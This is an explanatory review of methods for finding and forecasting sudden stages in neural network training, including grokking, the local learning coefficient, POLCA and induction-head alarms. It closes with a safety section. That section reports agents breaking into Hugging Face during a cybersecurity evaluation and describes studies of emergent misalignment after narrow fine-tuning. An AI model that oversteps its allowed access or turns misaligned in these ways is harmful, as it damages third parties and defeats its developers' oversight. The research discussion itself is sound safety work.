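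*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates how steeply the loss falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still applies the model to training on repeated text, where further passes don't supply examples of new rare skills.

If the model is even partly right, a smooth loss curve can't prove the sceptics' claim that progress is gradual. POLCA, which splits up changes in the loss, can be used to look for jumps hidden in the average.

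### Sudden in what, and over how long

Whether a change is sudden depends on both the quantity measured and the timescale. In a network trained on modular addition, the drop in test loss looked sudden on a plot of 40,000 epochs, but the cleanup phase in which it happened lasted 4,600 epochs, about a third of the training up to the end of that phase.

To show that a jump was an illusion, researchers need a quantity that changes smoothly and an independent reason to care about it. Smoothness alone is not enough because rescaling the vertical axis can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line, as 1/w does for the parity network. Accuracy per token is a reasonable choice because the model produces its answer one token at a time, and restricted loss is reasonable because it isolates a mechanism that researchers have identified. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's arithmetic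 may still care most about exact match.

### Causes and warnings

A hidden quantity that rises before a jump may not have caused it. To test this, researchers need to change the quantity during the plateau and then continue training. In modular addition, they could delete the key frequencies from the weights at epoch 5,000. If the circuit's growth determines when grokking happens, this should delay the jump by roughly the time the network needs to rebuild the circuit. Deleting equally large components at other frequencies should delay the jump much less, and copying in the circuit from epoch 8,000 should bring it forward.

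Restricted loss changes the output of one checkpoint without affecting later training, so it doesn't provide this test. Removing weight decay does affect training, but it may slow both the circuit's formation and the cleanup. Gopalani and Hu came closer with their adding task, where strengthening attention to the correct positions shortened the plateau.

Even a quantity that causes the jump may not help predict it. Nanda and colleagues needed the key frequencies to compute both of their measures, and they found these frequencies by studying the network after training. During a new run, nobody would yet know which frequencies to track. The network might even use a different algorithm, since *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work in which transformers learned modular addition with either of two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. Nanda and colleagues say they could not predict when grokking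 would happen.

The weight changes in sparse parity are easier to use, because researchers can measure them during training without knowing which entries matter. But they can't tell from a growing weight what the network is about to learn or how much longer it will take. If they search thousands of internal quantities after a jump, they will also find some that rose beforehand by chance. To test a precursor fairly, they therefore have to choose the measure, and the level that counts as a warning, before the next run begins.

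## Finding stage boundaries in a finished training run

Once a run is over, researchers can search its checkpoints for stages without knowing in advance what the model learned. They turn the checkpoints into one or more curves and apply a rule that divides the curves into periods. Most of these rules will also divide a curve that has no stages.

A simple method is change-point detection, which Manna and colleagues used to split a curve into two periods with different averages. If the curve is a sloping straight line, the best split is halfway along, and the two averages account for 75% of the line's variance. With five equal periods, the averages account for 96%. A good fit is therefore evidence of stages only if it is clearly better than the fit of a gradual trend.

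### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how many ways the parameters can vary near a point without raising the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at a minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ [ln(1/ε)]^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC and c and m are constants. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A low LLC therefore means that many nearby settings work almost equally well.

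For the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Each quadratic term contributes ½, a quartic term such as w⁴ contributes ¼, and a parameter that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. Steepness doesn't affect λ, so 100w² contributes ½, the same as w². In the two-factor model, the solutions form the curve ab = s. The loss rises across the curve but not along it, so λ = ½.

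Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real network. Researchers instead start a sampler at a checkpoint w*. It takes small downhill steps with added random noise, while a penalty pulls it back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*)

where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. A quadratic direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), however steep it is, and so adds the required ½ to the estimate.

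The trade-off between loss and complexity that Carroll and colleagues used to explain transience comes from a quantity called the free energy. With n examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 30.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred solution |
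|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 657 | A |
| 3,230 | 1,696 | 1,696 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 4,776 | B |

Posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F), so the switch is abrupt. The odds go from 100:1 in favour of A to 100:1 in favour of B within about 210 examples. Stages in ordinary training may follow the same trade-off, but this is only a hypothesis.

### Five stages in two small transformers

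In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used the LLC to divide two training runs into stages. One run trained a language model with two attention-only layers and about 3 million parameters. They smoothed its LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, at points where the slope was zero or locally closest to zero. The changes therefore happen during the stages and the boundaries mark pauses, whereas boundaries usually mark the changes themselves.

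| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which tokens follow each other |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Attention to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

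The model's predictions came closest to the real frequencies of token pairs around the first boundary. Until then, deleting the model's information about token positions had made almost no difference. In the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from one another's output, before the circuit had any measurable effect.

The induction heads are the best-supported match because Olsson and colleagues had already defined measures for both the heads and in-context learning. The researchers had more freedom to choose what to measure in the other stages, and they did not establish why the LLC fell in the third.

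The other model had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its context. By step 1,000 it predicted roughly zero for every input, which is the best answer without using the context. By step 40,000 it had learned to use the examples. In the next two stages, which ended at steps 126,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. The LLC fell by 56 over these two stages. Meanwhile, many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero, which stopped other parameters from affecting the output and may explain part of the fall. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage, from step 320,000 to 500,000.

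Training with five seeds gave similar stages. All five language models had the first four stages, but in three of them the last stage split into two. All five regression models had the same five stages.

This agreement matters because single estimates are noisy. In the regression model, repeating an estimate with different sampler noise gave a standard deviation of about 4.2, more than the entire LLC rise of 3.6 in the last stage. To make the curves smoother, Hoogland and colleagues used the same random noise sequence at every checkpoint. This makes neighbouring checkpoints easier to compare, but a smooth curve can still contain errors that all the checkpoints share.

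The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. In the language model, nβ was 21.7, so an LLC increase of 26 means that the gap between the sampled settings' average loss and the checkpoint's loss grew by 1.2 nats. Those samples are far outside the tiny neighbourhood in the definition. The estimate may still track real changes, but its exact value is hard to interpret.

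The theory also has trouble explaining falling LLCs. The example with solutions A and B explains why the LLC might rise as the loss falls. A solution with a lower LLC and the same loss would also have lower free energy, but that doesn't explain why training reaches it so late.

### The LLC of a single head

An LLC for the whole model doesn't show which part changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated an LLC for each attention head by letting the sampler vary only that head's weights. In the same kind of language model, the curves for different heads began alike and then separated. Clustering the curves by shape recovered the types of head that the researchers had identified from behaviour, such as induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token.

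In the second layer, heads with simple rules, such as induction, had lower LLCs than heads that memorised many common token sequences. Two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. Removing that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it had partly specialised in code.

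Wang and colleagues could not guarantee that their LLC values were accurate, but they had reason to trust the estimates' ranking of the heads. Comparing the complexity of two heads is therefore safer than claiming a specific value for either.

### Stages in a gridworld agent

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning. Regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's own, replaces the loss. The proof requires that no possible sequence of moves earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point. Deterministic environments satisfy this if the network can represent an optimal policy.

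They tested the theory with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was always in the top-left corner in some episodes and at a random location in the others. A typical run had three phases:

| What the mouse did | Average LLC | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was | 28 | 6 |
| Headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way | 126 | 47 |
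| Went straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The averages come from 25 runs with different seeds. Regret fell and the LLC rose rapidly at each change of phase, as the theory predicts. But the researchers identified the phases from the agent's behaviour, not from the LLC, and chose training settings that made two transitions as common as possible. The experiment is good evidence that the LLC rises at known transitions, but it doesn't test whether the LLC can find unknown ones.

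The LLC also declined gradually in the second half of the last phase, while the agent's behaviour hardly changed. Someone with only the LLC curve might look for a new behaviour that wasn't there.

### Looking for jumps along separate directions

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a three-step method for finding sudden changes that are not visible in the average loss.

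The method first builds a set of directions in parameter space. At regular intervals during training, it adds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions already in the set. For a model that learned addition, this gave 50 directions, one for every 200 steps.

Second, it divides the change in each token's loss among these directions. If Δ is the change in the parameters between two checkpoints, g the gradient of the token's loss and h its curvature along direction b, then the part of the change that belongs to b is approximately

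(b·g)(b·Δ) + ½h(b·Δ)²

For example, a single update might lower a token's loss by 0.3 along one direction and raise it by 0.3 along another. The token's total loss would stay the same, but POLCA would record both changes.

Third, it adds up these changes over training and groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes. It does this separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several groups.

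Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated the digit positions, but it didn't separate the digits that needed a carried 1 from those that didn't. In the best group, 51% of tokens involved a carry, close to the 45% expected by chance when adding two random digits. In POLCA's best group, 97% did.

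Part of this advantage may come from having more chances to find a good group, because POLCA gives a set of groups for each direction while the ordinary loss gives only one set. With random directions instead, the best group was still 90% carries.

The choice of direction affected timing more. Kangaslahti and colleagues dated each change with the formula from *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, which finds where a curve turns most sharply. The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000. With POLCA's directions, 36% of groups had an average date after that step, compared with 3% with random directions and none with the ordinary loss.

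However, the formula gives a date for any curve, so pure noise in a run of 10,000 steps would give an average date near step 5,000 and count as a hidden breakthrough. The low figure for random directions is some evidence against noise as the explanation, but POLCA selects sharply curved directions, along which training often oscillates. The researchers removed directions where the average loss rose, but this filter doesn't remove every oscillation.

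They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the curve for noun phrases that rename the noun before them mirrored the curve for similar phrases, such as items in a list. Comparing these groups with random groups of tokens would show how often a simple description arises by chance.

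### Hidden states, output paths and word counts

In a hidden Markov model, every checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved states. Each state has typical measurements and a probability of moving to each of the other states. A boundary is a step where the most likely state changes. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, fitted such models to 14 statistics of the weights, including their average size and variance. They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, as the free energy does, but bases its complexity penalty on the number of parameters.

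In modular addition, 40 runs took several different paths through the states. The fastest of three featured runs went directly from the first state to the one with low loss, while the slowest passed through two others first. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend longer in it tend to converge later. This correlation doesn't show that the detour caused the delay.

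The same method divided smooth training into states. All 40 runs of an image-recognition network followed the same path through these states, and the overall size of the weights grew at every transition. The states could be slices of a gradual trend, like the five periods of the straight line. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applied the same statistics to language models and also selected five states, but it used them only as a coarse way to divide training when comparing orders of training data. Having the same number of states as LLC stages doesn't show that the two correspond.

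Principal-component analysis can show a similar path without assigning checkpoints to states. Researchers record a model's outputs on fixed inputs at every checkpoint, find the directions in which the outputs vary most, and plot the run along the first two. A turn in the plot may mark a stage boundary. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this kind of analysis alongside hidden Markov models.

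But a long random walk in many dimensions also gives a smooth, curved path, and its first principal component accounts for about 61% of the variation. Against that baseline, Hoogland and colleagues found similar curves in how their language model represented token positions, but the first component accounted for 94%, which suggests real structure in the positions. A plot of outputs over training needs a comparable check before anyone treats its turns as stages.

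*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looked for a transition in the text generated by a 3.6-million-parameter character-level model trained on Shakespeare. Across five seeds, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of distinct misspelled words peaked near epoch 250 before falling. The study placed a transition at epochs 230–250, although the number of distinct correctly spelled words grew fastest between epochs 250 and 400.

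The study also counted correct words in blocks of 21 and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. It treated a ratio of 1 as random and a lower ratio as a sign of hidden order. However, if each word is independently correct with probability p, the ratio for a block of fixed length is 1 − p. As p rises from 10% to 80%, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for incorrect ones. This is the reversal that the study interpreted as a reorganisation, so the ratios add little to the evidence that the model was spelling more words correctly.

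### Cost and common errors

| Method | What it needs | Settings that can move a boundary | Likely false boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | Many sampling steps at every checkpoint | Sampler, smoothing, tolerance for a near-zero slope | Noise in a nearly flat curve |
| POLCA | Curvature, token gradients and closely spaced checkpoints | Directions, minimum group size | Oscillation |
| Hidden Markov model | Weight statistics, preferably from many runs | Statistics, number of states | A slice of a gradual trend |
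| Principal components of outputs | Outputs on fixed inputs | Inputs, checkpoint spacing | A turn in a random walk |
| Word statistics | Generated text and a word list | Sampling method, block length | A wrong baseline for chance |

Estimating the LLC takes a lot of compute even for small models. The main language-model curve took about 200 hours on one A100, a high-end graphics processor. The additional runs used fewer sampling chains and took about two hours each on a TPU, Google's specialised chip. Hoogland and colleagues expect the number of sampling steps per checkpoint to stay roughly constant as models grow, but each step takes more compute.

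POLCA needs especially dense checkpoints. In the addition task, checkpoints were at most 20 steps apart, and Kangaslahti and colleagues note that this may not be feasible for large models. LLC estimation can work with wider spacing, but short stages are then easy to miss. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the language model's third stage would have contained only two checkpoints.

### A fair test against the loss curve

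These methods are worth the extra work only if they reveal something that the slope of the loss doesn't. In the regression model, two of the four LLC boundaries were clearly visible in the loss. The language model provides stronger evidence that the LLC adds information. In its second, third and fourth stages, the loss fell by an average of 0.43, 0.47 and 0.40 nats per doubling of training time, while the LLC rose, fell and rose again. But averages over whole stages could hide sharper changes in the loss at the boundaries.

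Hoogland and colleagues plot the slopes of both curves, but a fair test would need to score how well each one locates stage boundaries. Researchers would first have to choose a list of events, such as the formation of induction heads, and date them without looking at either curve. Both methods should then use the same checkpoints and propose the same number of boundaries, with settings tuned on some seeds and tested on others. Because the average loss is an unusually weak baseline, the comparison should also include the rate of change of the loss slope and separate losses for different kinds of token.

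The score also has to allow for chance matches. Suppose a method places four boundaries at random on a logarithmic axis from step 100 to step 50,000, and a boundary counts as correct if it is within 20% of an event's step number. Each event then has about a one in four chance of matching a boundary. Testing each method on runs with smooth, gradual learning would show how often it reports a boundary when there is none.

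Changing the model would make the test stronger. Smeared keys make induction heads form earlier, so a method that detects when these heads form should place the corresponding boundary earlier by the same amount.

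## Forecasting a transition before it happens

A stage boundary found after a run has finished is too late to act on. A forecast has to state in advance which capability will appear and when. Researchers can estimate the time from the training settings before the run starts, then adjust the estimate for a particular seed using measurements taken during the run. Smaller or fine-tuned models can help them estimate how good a model has to become before it gains the capability.

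Many studies report a signal that rises before a transition without scoring it as a forecast. Howe does so with five terms:

- The event is the first time a measure of behaviour crosses a fixed level.
- The alarm is the first time a signal crosses a level chosen in advance. Each run gets at most one.
- The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the event. If the event happens without an alarm, the forecaster has missed it.
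- The false-alarm rate is the share of runs with an alarm among those where the capability never appears.
- Interval coverage is the share of events that fall within the forecast range. A 90% interval should contain about nine events in ten.

Lead time has to be read together with how well a forecast ranks runs from earliest to latest transition. An alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead but doesn't distinguish early transitions from late ones, while a rule that detects the transition as it happens can rank the runs perfectly without giving any notice.

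The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the consequences of each. Barez and colleagues cite work on forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text. In that case, a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm only wastes a trial run that uses little compute.

### Forecasts from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, derived a formula for when induction heads begin to form:

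updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

B is the batch size, in sequences per update, and C is the context size, in tokens per sequence. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Model size made no significant difference.

When the formula was fitted to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, its predicted token counts had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed counts. In tests that held out a fifth of the models at a time, it explained 77–93% of the variation in timing among the held-out models.

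For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. In Howe's measurements, Pythia's induction score was still 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens and reached 0.93 by 2.1 billion.

Part of the gap could arise because the formula predicts when the transition starts rather than when it finishes. Aoyama and colleagues fitted three straight lines to each model's induction score and took the first bend, where the rise begins, as the onset. Models get better at predicting the repeated token slightly later, and a separate fit for that accuracy gives about 450 updates, or 0.95 billion tokens. But at step 512, or 1.07 billion tokens, even the induction score had hardly started to rise. The forecast of its onset therefore seems to be at least 30% too early, although Pythia models were among the 35 used to fit the formula. A correlation of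 0.986 is compatible with errors this large because the number of tokens per update ranged from about 500 to 2 million.

The training data also affect whether induction heads form. In experiments with artificial text, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often tokens repeated and how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the next token matched at least 30% of the time, but not if it matched 20% of the time or less.

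The formula has no term for the learning rate, which was the same in all the models that Aoyama and colleagues themselves trained. It also predicts the same transition time for every seed, but in their repeat runs, the number of updates before the transition had a standard deviation of about 2% to 16% across three seeds, depending on the settings.

### An alarm from the previous-token head

Howe used the induction circuit's previous-token head as a precursor to forecast when the transition would happen for each seed. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, with identical settings but different seeds, on an artificial language that contained repeated passages. The transition was defined as a copying advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated random sequences in two consecutive tests. It happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

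The alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. Seeds with earlier alarms tended strongly to have earlier transitions, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to the transition. A rule based on the training loss only matched that correlation, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. Its median lead was just 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change that was already under way. The slight improvement in copying before the transition had almost no relation to when the transition happened.

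Howe then used 15 of the 30 seeds to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The event fell within this interval for all 15 other seeds. The interval is 300 steps wide. Without an alarm, a single interval would have to span 1,750 steps to cover the event for all 30 seeds.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction. Ten trained on the same language without repeated passages, so copying did not help, and five had only one layer. None of the 15 runs set off the alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but the models could predict this simple language without that head.

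Three blind tests followed, with the rules fixed before the new runs began.

| What changed | Forecast range for the event | Events inside the range | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | 0 |

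The samples are small, so ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true coverage of only about 74%, and five out of five with only 55%. Still, the predictions were made before the runs took place, which is rare in this field. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence for internal warning signs comes from studying completed runs.

### A language that triggers false alarms

The alarm worked partly because the models had no other use for a previous-token head. Howe therefore designed a language in which the previous token helped predict the next one even without copying. In this language, the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

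Neither the previous-token score nor an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour was reliable on its own. A combined alarm, which went off only when both crossed their thresholds at the same test, gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten ordinary runs, it ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across all the experiments when the alarm was suited to the language. With so few runs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. A precursor that other skills also need can cause false alarms, so the blocked runs should include cases where the model has another reason to develop it.

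### Why a fixed delay fails

The delay stayed at about 975 steps in the first two blind tests because the changes in those tests hardly affected the speed of learning. When Howe halved the learning rate, the delay became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

The ratio of the two times was more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the time to the event (range 0.739 to 0.898), so the event should come at about 1.19 times the alarm step. If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the best estimate for the event is step 5,950, and the range used in the third blind test is 5,550 to 6,800.

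This rule can still work when the speed of learning changes, but it is much less precise. For the original 30 seeds, its range would be about 1,300 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750-step spread of the events. Howe found the ratio after looking at the data and has no tested explanation for it. The ratio might differ for another architecture or capability.

The order of events also holds in larger public models, although the timing is less clear. At 1 billion training tokens, OLMo 2 had a previous-token head but no copying advantage. Copying was present at the next checkpoint Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens, so the head could have preceded copying by anything up to 20 billion tokens.

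### Warnings before grokking

Forecasting grokking starts with predicting whether the network will generalise at all. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured oscillations in the training loss during the first 400 steps of training on modular arithmetic, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Across these combinations, the pattern of oscillations resembled the pattern of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps, so early oscillations might identify the runs worth continuing. But learning rate and weight decay can affect both oscillations and grokking, so a fair test would check whether the oscillations predict anything that these settings don't. Notsawo and colleagues did not report lead times or false-alarm rates.

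Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used a measure of curvature called the commutator defect. To compute it, the model is trained from the same starting point in two ways, with one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, and with the same batches in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, scaled by the step sizes. It rose before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a task about nested brackets, and in 11 of the 12 that grokked on SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions.

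Only two of the 29 runs failed to grok, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The signal is also a poor guide to the date. On SCAN, Xu fitted the formula

lead = 0.149 × (time to grokking)^1.18

For any run that takes more than about 39,000 steps to grok, this gives a lead time longer than the run, yet the slowest run took about 115,000 steps. At slow learning rates, the alarm came with 90–97% of the wait for grokking remaining.

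Other warnings are spectral: they come from the eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived one related to heat capacity and applied it to four kinds of transition. According to Howe, they did not report lead times or false-alarm rates, or compare it with simpler signals. Spectral signals can also come too late. In Xu's experiments, weight changes became less concentrated along one direction before grokking on the bracket task, but after grokking on SCAN.

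Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, measured false alarms. They tracked the probabilities that a small transformer gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples, and fitted a linear rule to how these probabilities changed over short periods. Their alarm went off when the rule's error exceeded ten times its baseline in two periods in a row.

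On 17 test runs, this rule caught four of the five that grokked but also gave false alarms in six of the 12 that didn't, so 60% of its alarms were wrong. The median lead time was 1,068 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 142 to 2,426. On a different set of seeds, the same rule caught none of the grokking runs. The signal was good at ranking grokking runs above the others, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so much of the difficulty was in choosing a threshold in advance.

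Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, and reports several failures. On the digit task, a forecaster that combined several measures predicted grokking a median of 10,400 steps ahead on new seeds. It lost this lead when interventions changed the usual relationship between weight size and the timing of grokking. The interventions disrupted the same measures that had helped it avoid false alarms. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave useful warning, but was more prone to false alarms.

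On modular arithmetic, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%, because some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before generalising. Thresholds fitted on one task also failed on the other. One of Howe's spectral measures seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a new test it gave false alarms and mainly detected the experimental intervention.

### Forecasts from fine-tuning smaller models

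The forecasts so far concern training time. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, instead asked how low a model's pretraining loss must be before it can do a task from a few examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. They described this with two equations:

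accuracy = b + m × max(E − L, 0)

E = k(log D)^a + c

L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which accuracy begins to rise, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Reducing D to the number of examples in a prompt gives the forecast for a model that has not been fine-tuned.

They fitted the equations to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss where accuracy began to rise. They also left out later checkpoints to measure how early a forecast could succeed. On the MMLU exam, the first model with the ability had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model used for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for school maths, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

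Snell and colleagues already had the larger models' results and compared versions of their equations on the same four benchmarks, so new benchmarks would be a harder test. They also made a forecast, which they couldn't check, for APPS, a set of programming problems that Llama 2 almost never solved. They predicted that improvement would start at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. This conversion suggests that the 0.1-nat margin is generous, since an error of that size could correspond to more than a factor of two in model size.

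Repeated sampling is another option if small models succeed occasionally. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which measures small models' success rates, even when they are too low for an ordinary test to detect, and uses them to predict the success rates of larger models. Fine-tuning can help even when successes are too rare for this, but it requires training examples for the task. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that it may also work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

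### Unknown precursors and single large runs

Howe could choose a precursor because earlier research had worked out how induction heads function. Most capabilities have no known precursor, and finding one usually requires a model that already has the capability, as it did for the progress measures for grokking. Precursor alarms therefore work better for abilities that reappear in each new model than for those appearing for the first time. Fine-tuning a smaller model might provide an early example to study, but Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the usual internal change or only brings out an ability the model already has.

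A general signal would avoid the need for a known precursor. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a ratio computed from hidden states alone, without labels, and reports that it signals the start of usable structure many epochs before performance measures change. Such a signal could show that some structure is about to form, but researchers would still have to find out which capability it supports. Howe's failed spectral measure also needed no labels, so researchers need to test this kind of signal on blocked runs before relying on it.

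Laboratories that train one large model have no other seeds for calibrating an interval and no blocked runs at the same scale. They could train extra seeds and blocked runs at a smaller scale, blocking the capability by removing the data it depends on or changing the architecture. But they would have to assume that the ratio between alarm and event stays the same in the large model. Howe measured that ratio only for induction, and mostly in two-layer models. Laboratories would also need to check it again after any change in the training method that affects the speed of learning.

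Even if the ratio holds, the warning may be short. Pythia's copying ability appeared by about step 1,000 of 143,000, so an alarm at 0.843 of that time would have given about 160 steps of warning, or 0.1% of the full run. For a capability that appears halfway through training, the warning would be about 8% of the run.

A laboratory with a single run could still test its forecasts by making them for many skills at once. Before training, it would set the alarm and interval for each skill, including some it expects the model not to learn. Afterwards, it could count the misses, the false alarms and the events that fell inside their intervals. The results would not be independent, because an unusual run could shift many skills together, but they would provide a first check of the method at the scale where the laboratory wants to use it.

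## What stagewise training means for anticipating dangerous capabilities

The argument that sudden learning is a safety problem has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A dangerous ability, or a tendency to cause harm, can develop within a short stretch of training.
2. Developers test models only at intervals.
3. A model can therefore become dangerous and remain so for some time before anyone tests it.

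Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. If a little extra training can produce an ability, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model.

A model could do harm before release, so even a good test of the finished model may find the danger too late. The company may already be using the model internally, and someone could steal it. During reinforcement learning, the model may also run code and use the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is evidence that a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, though not that its abilities developed suddenly.

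### How much a testing schedule can miss

Suppose a developer tests a model each time the total amount of training has grown by a factor T, and a transition takes place while training grows by a smaller factor w. If the transition is equally likely to start anywhere on a logarithmic axis, the chance that it falls wholly between two tests is

1 − (ln w / ln T)

If developers test a model each time the amount of training quadruples, a transition that completes within a doubling will fall entirely between two tests half the time. The ability will be absent in the earlier test and complete in the later one. If the last test comes at the end of the run, the one before it came a quarter of the way through, with no tests in between.

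A warning sign helps only if someone tests for it before the transition. If tests happen each time training grows by a factor of T, and the warning sign appears when training must still grow by a factor of v to reach the transition, the chance of a test in between is ln v / ln T, or 100% if v is at least T. The table applies this formula to Howe's warning sign for induction heads and to the shortest and longest advance warnings that Snell and colleagues got by fine-tuning weaker models.

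| Warning | Window | Test at every fourfold increase | Test at every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for induction heads | 1.19 | 13% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning, common-sense questions | 1.9 | 46% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, MMLU exam | 4.3 | 100% | 100% |

To guarantee a test inside the shortest window, the developer would have to test at every 19% increase, or about 27 times between 1% of the run and its end, compared with four times on the fourfold schedule. The fine-tuning leads come from comparing models of different sizes, so they may not hold within a single run. The percentages are upper limits, because a test can miss a warning sign.

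### Would a dangerous ability appear suddenly?

Many of the clearest transitions involve narrow skills, such as copying a repeated token. A dangerous ability such as carrying out a cyberattack draws on many skills, and if the model learns them at different times, its overall progress may be smooth. Even on the MMLU exam, where Du and colleagues found a threshold, scores rose gradually after models had crossed that threshold.

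However, a single mistake can make an attack fail, so a test that counts only complete attacks may show a late jump, as exact-match scoring does. A test of the separate steps would show the improvement earlier. Gradual progress also gives warning only if it is slow compared with the testing schedule. An ability that develops over a threefold increase in training can develop entirely between two tests on the fourfold schedule.

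### Misalignment during fine-tuning

The most direct evidence about harmful tendencies comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour during such fine-tuning, along with a peak in the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient). The same year, Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed after this peak. Changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour, and alignment worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

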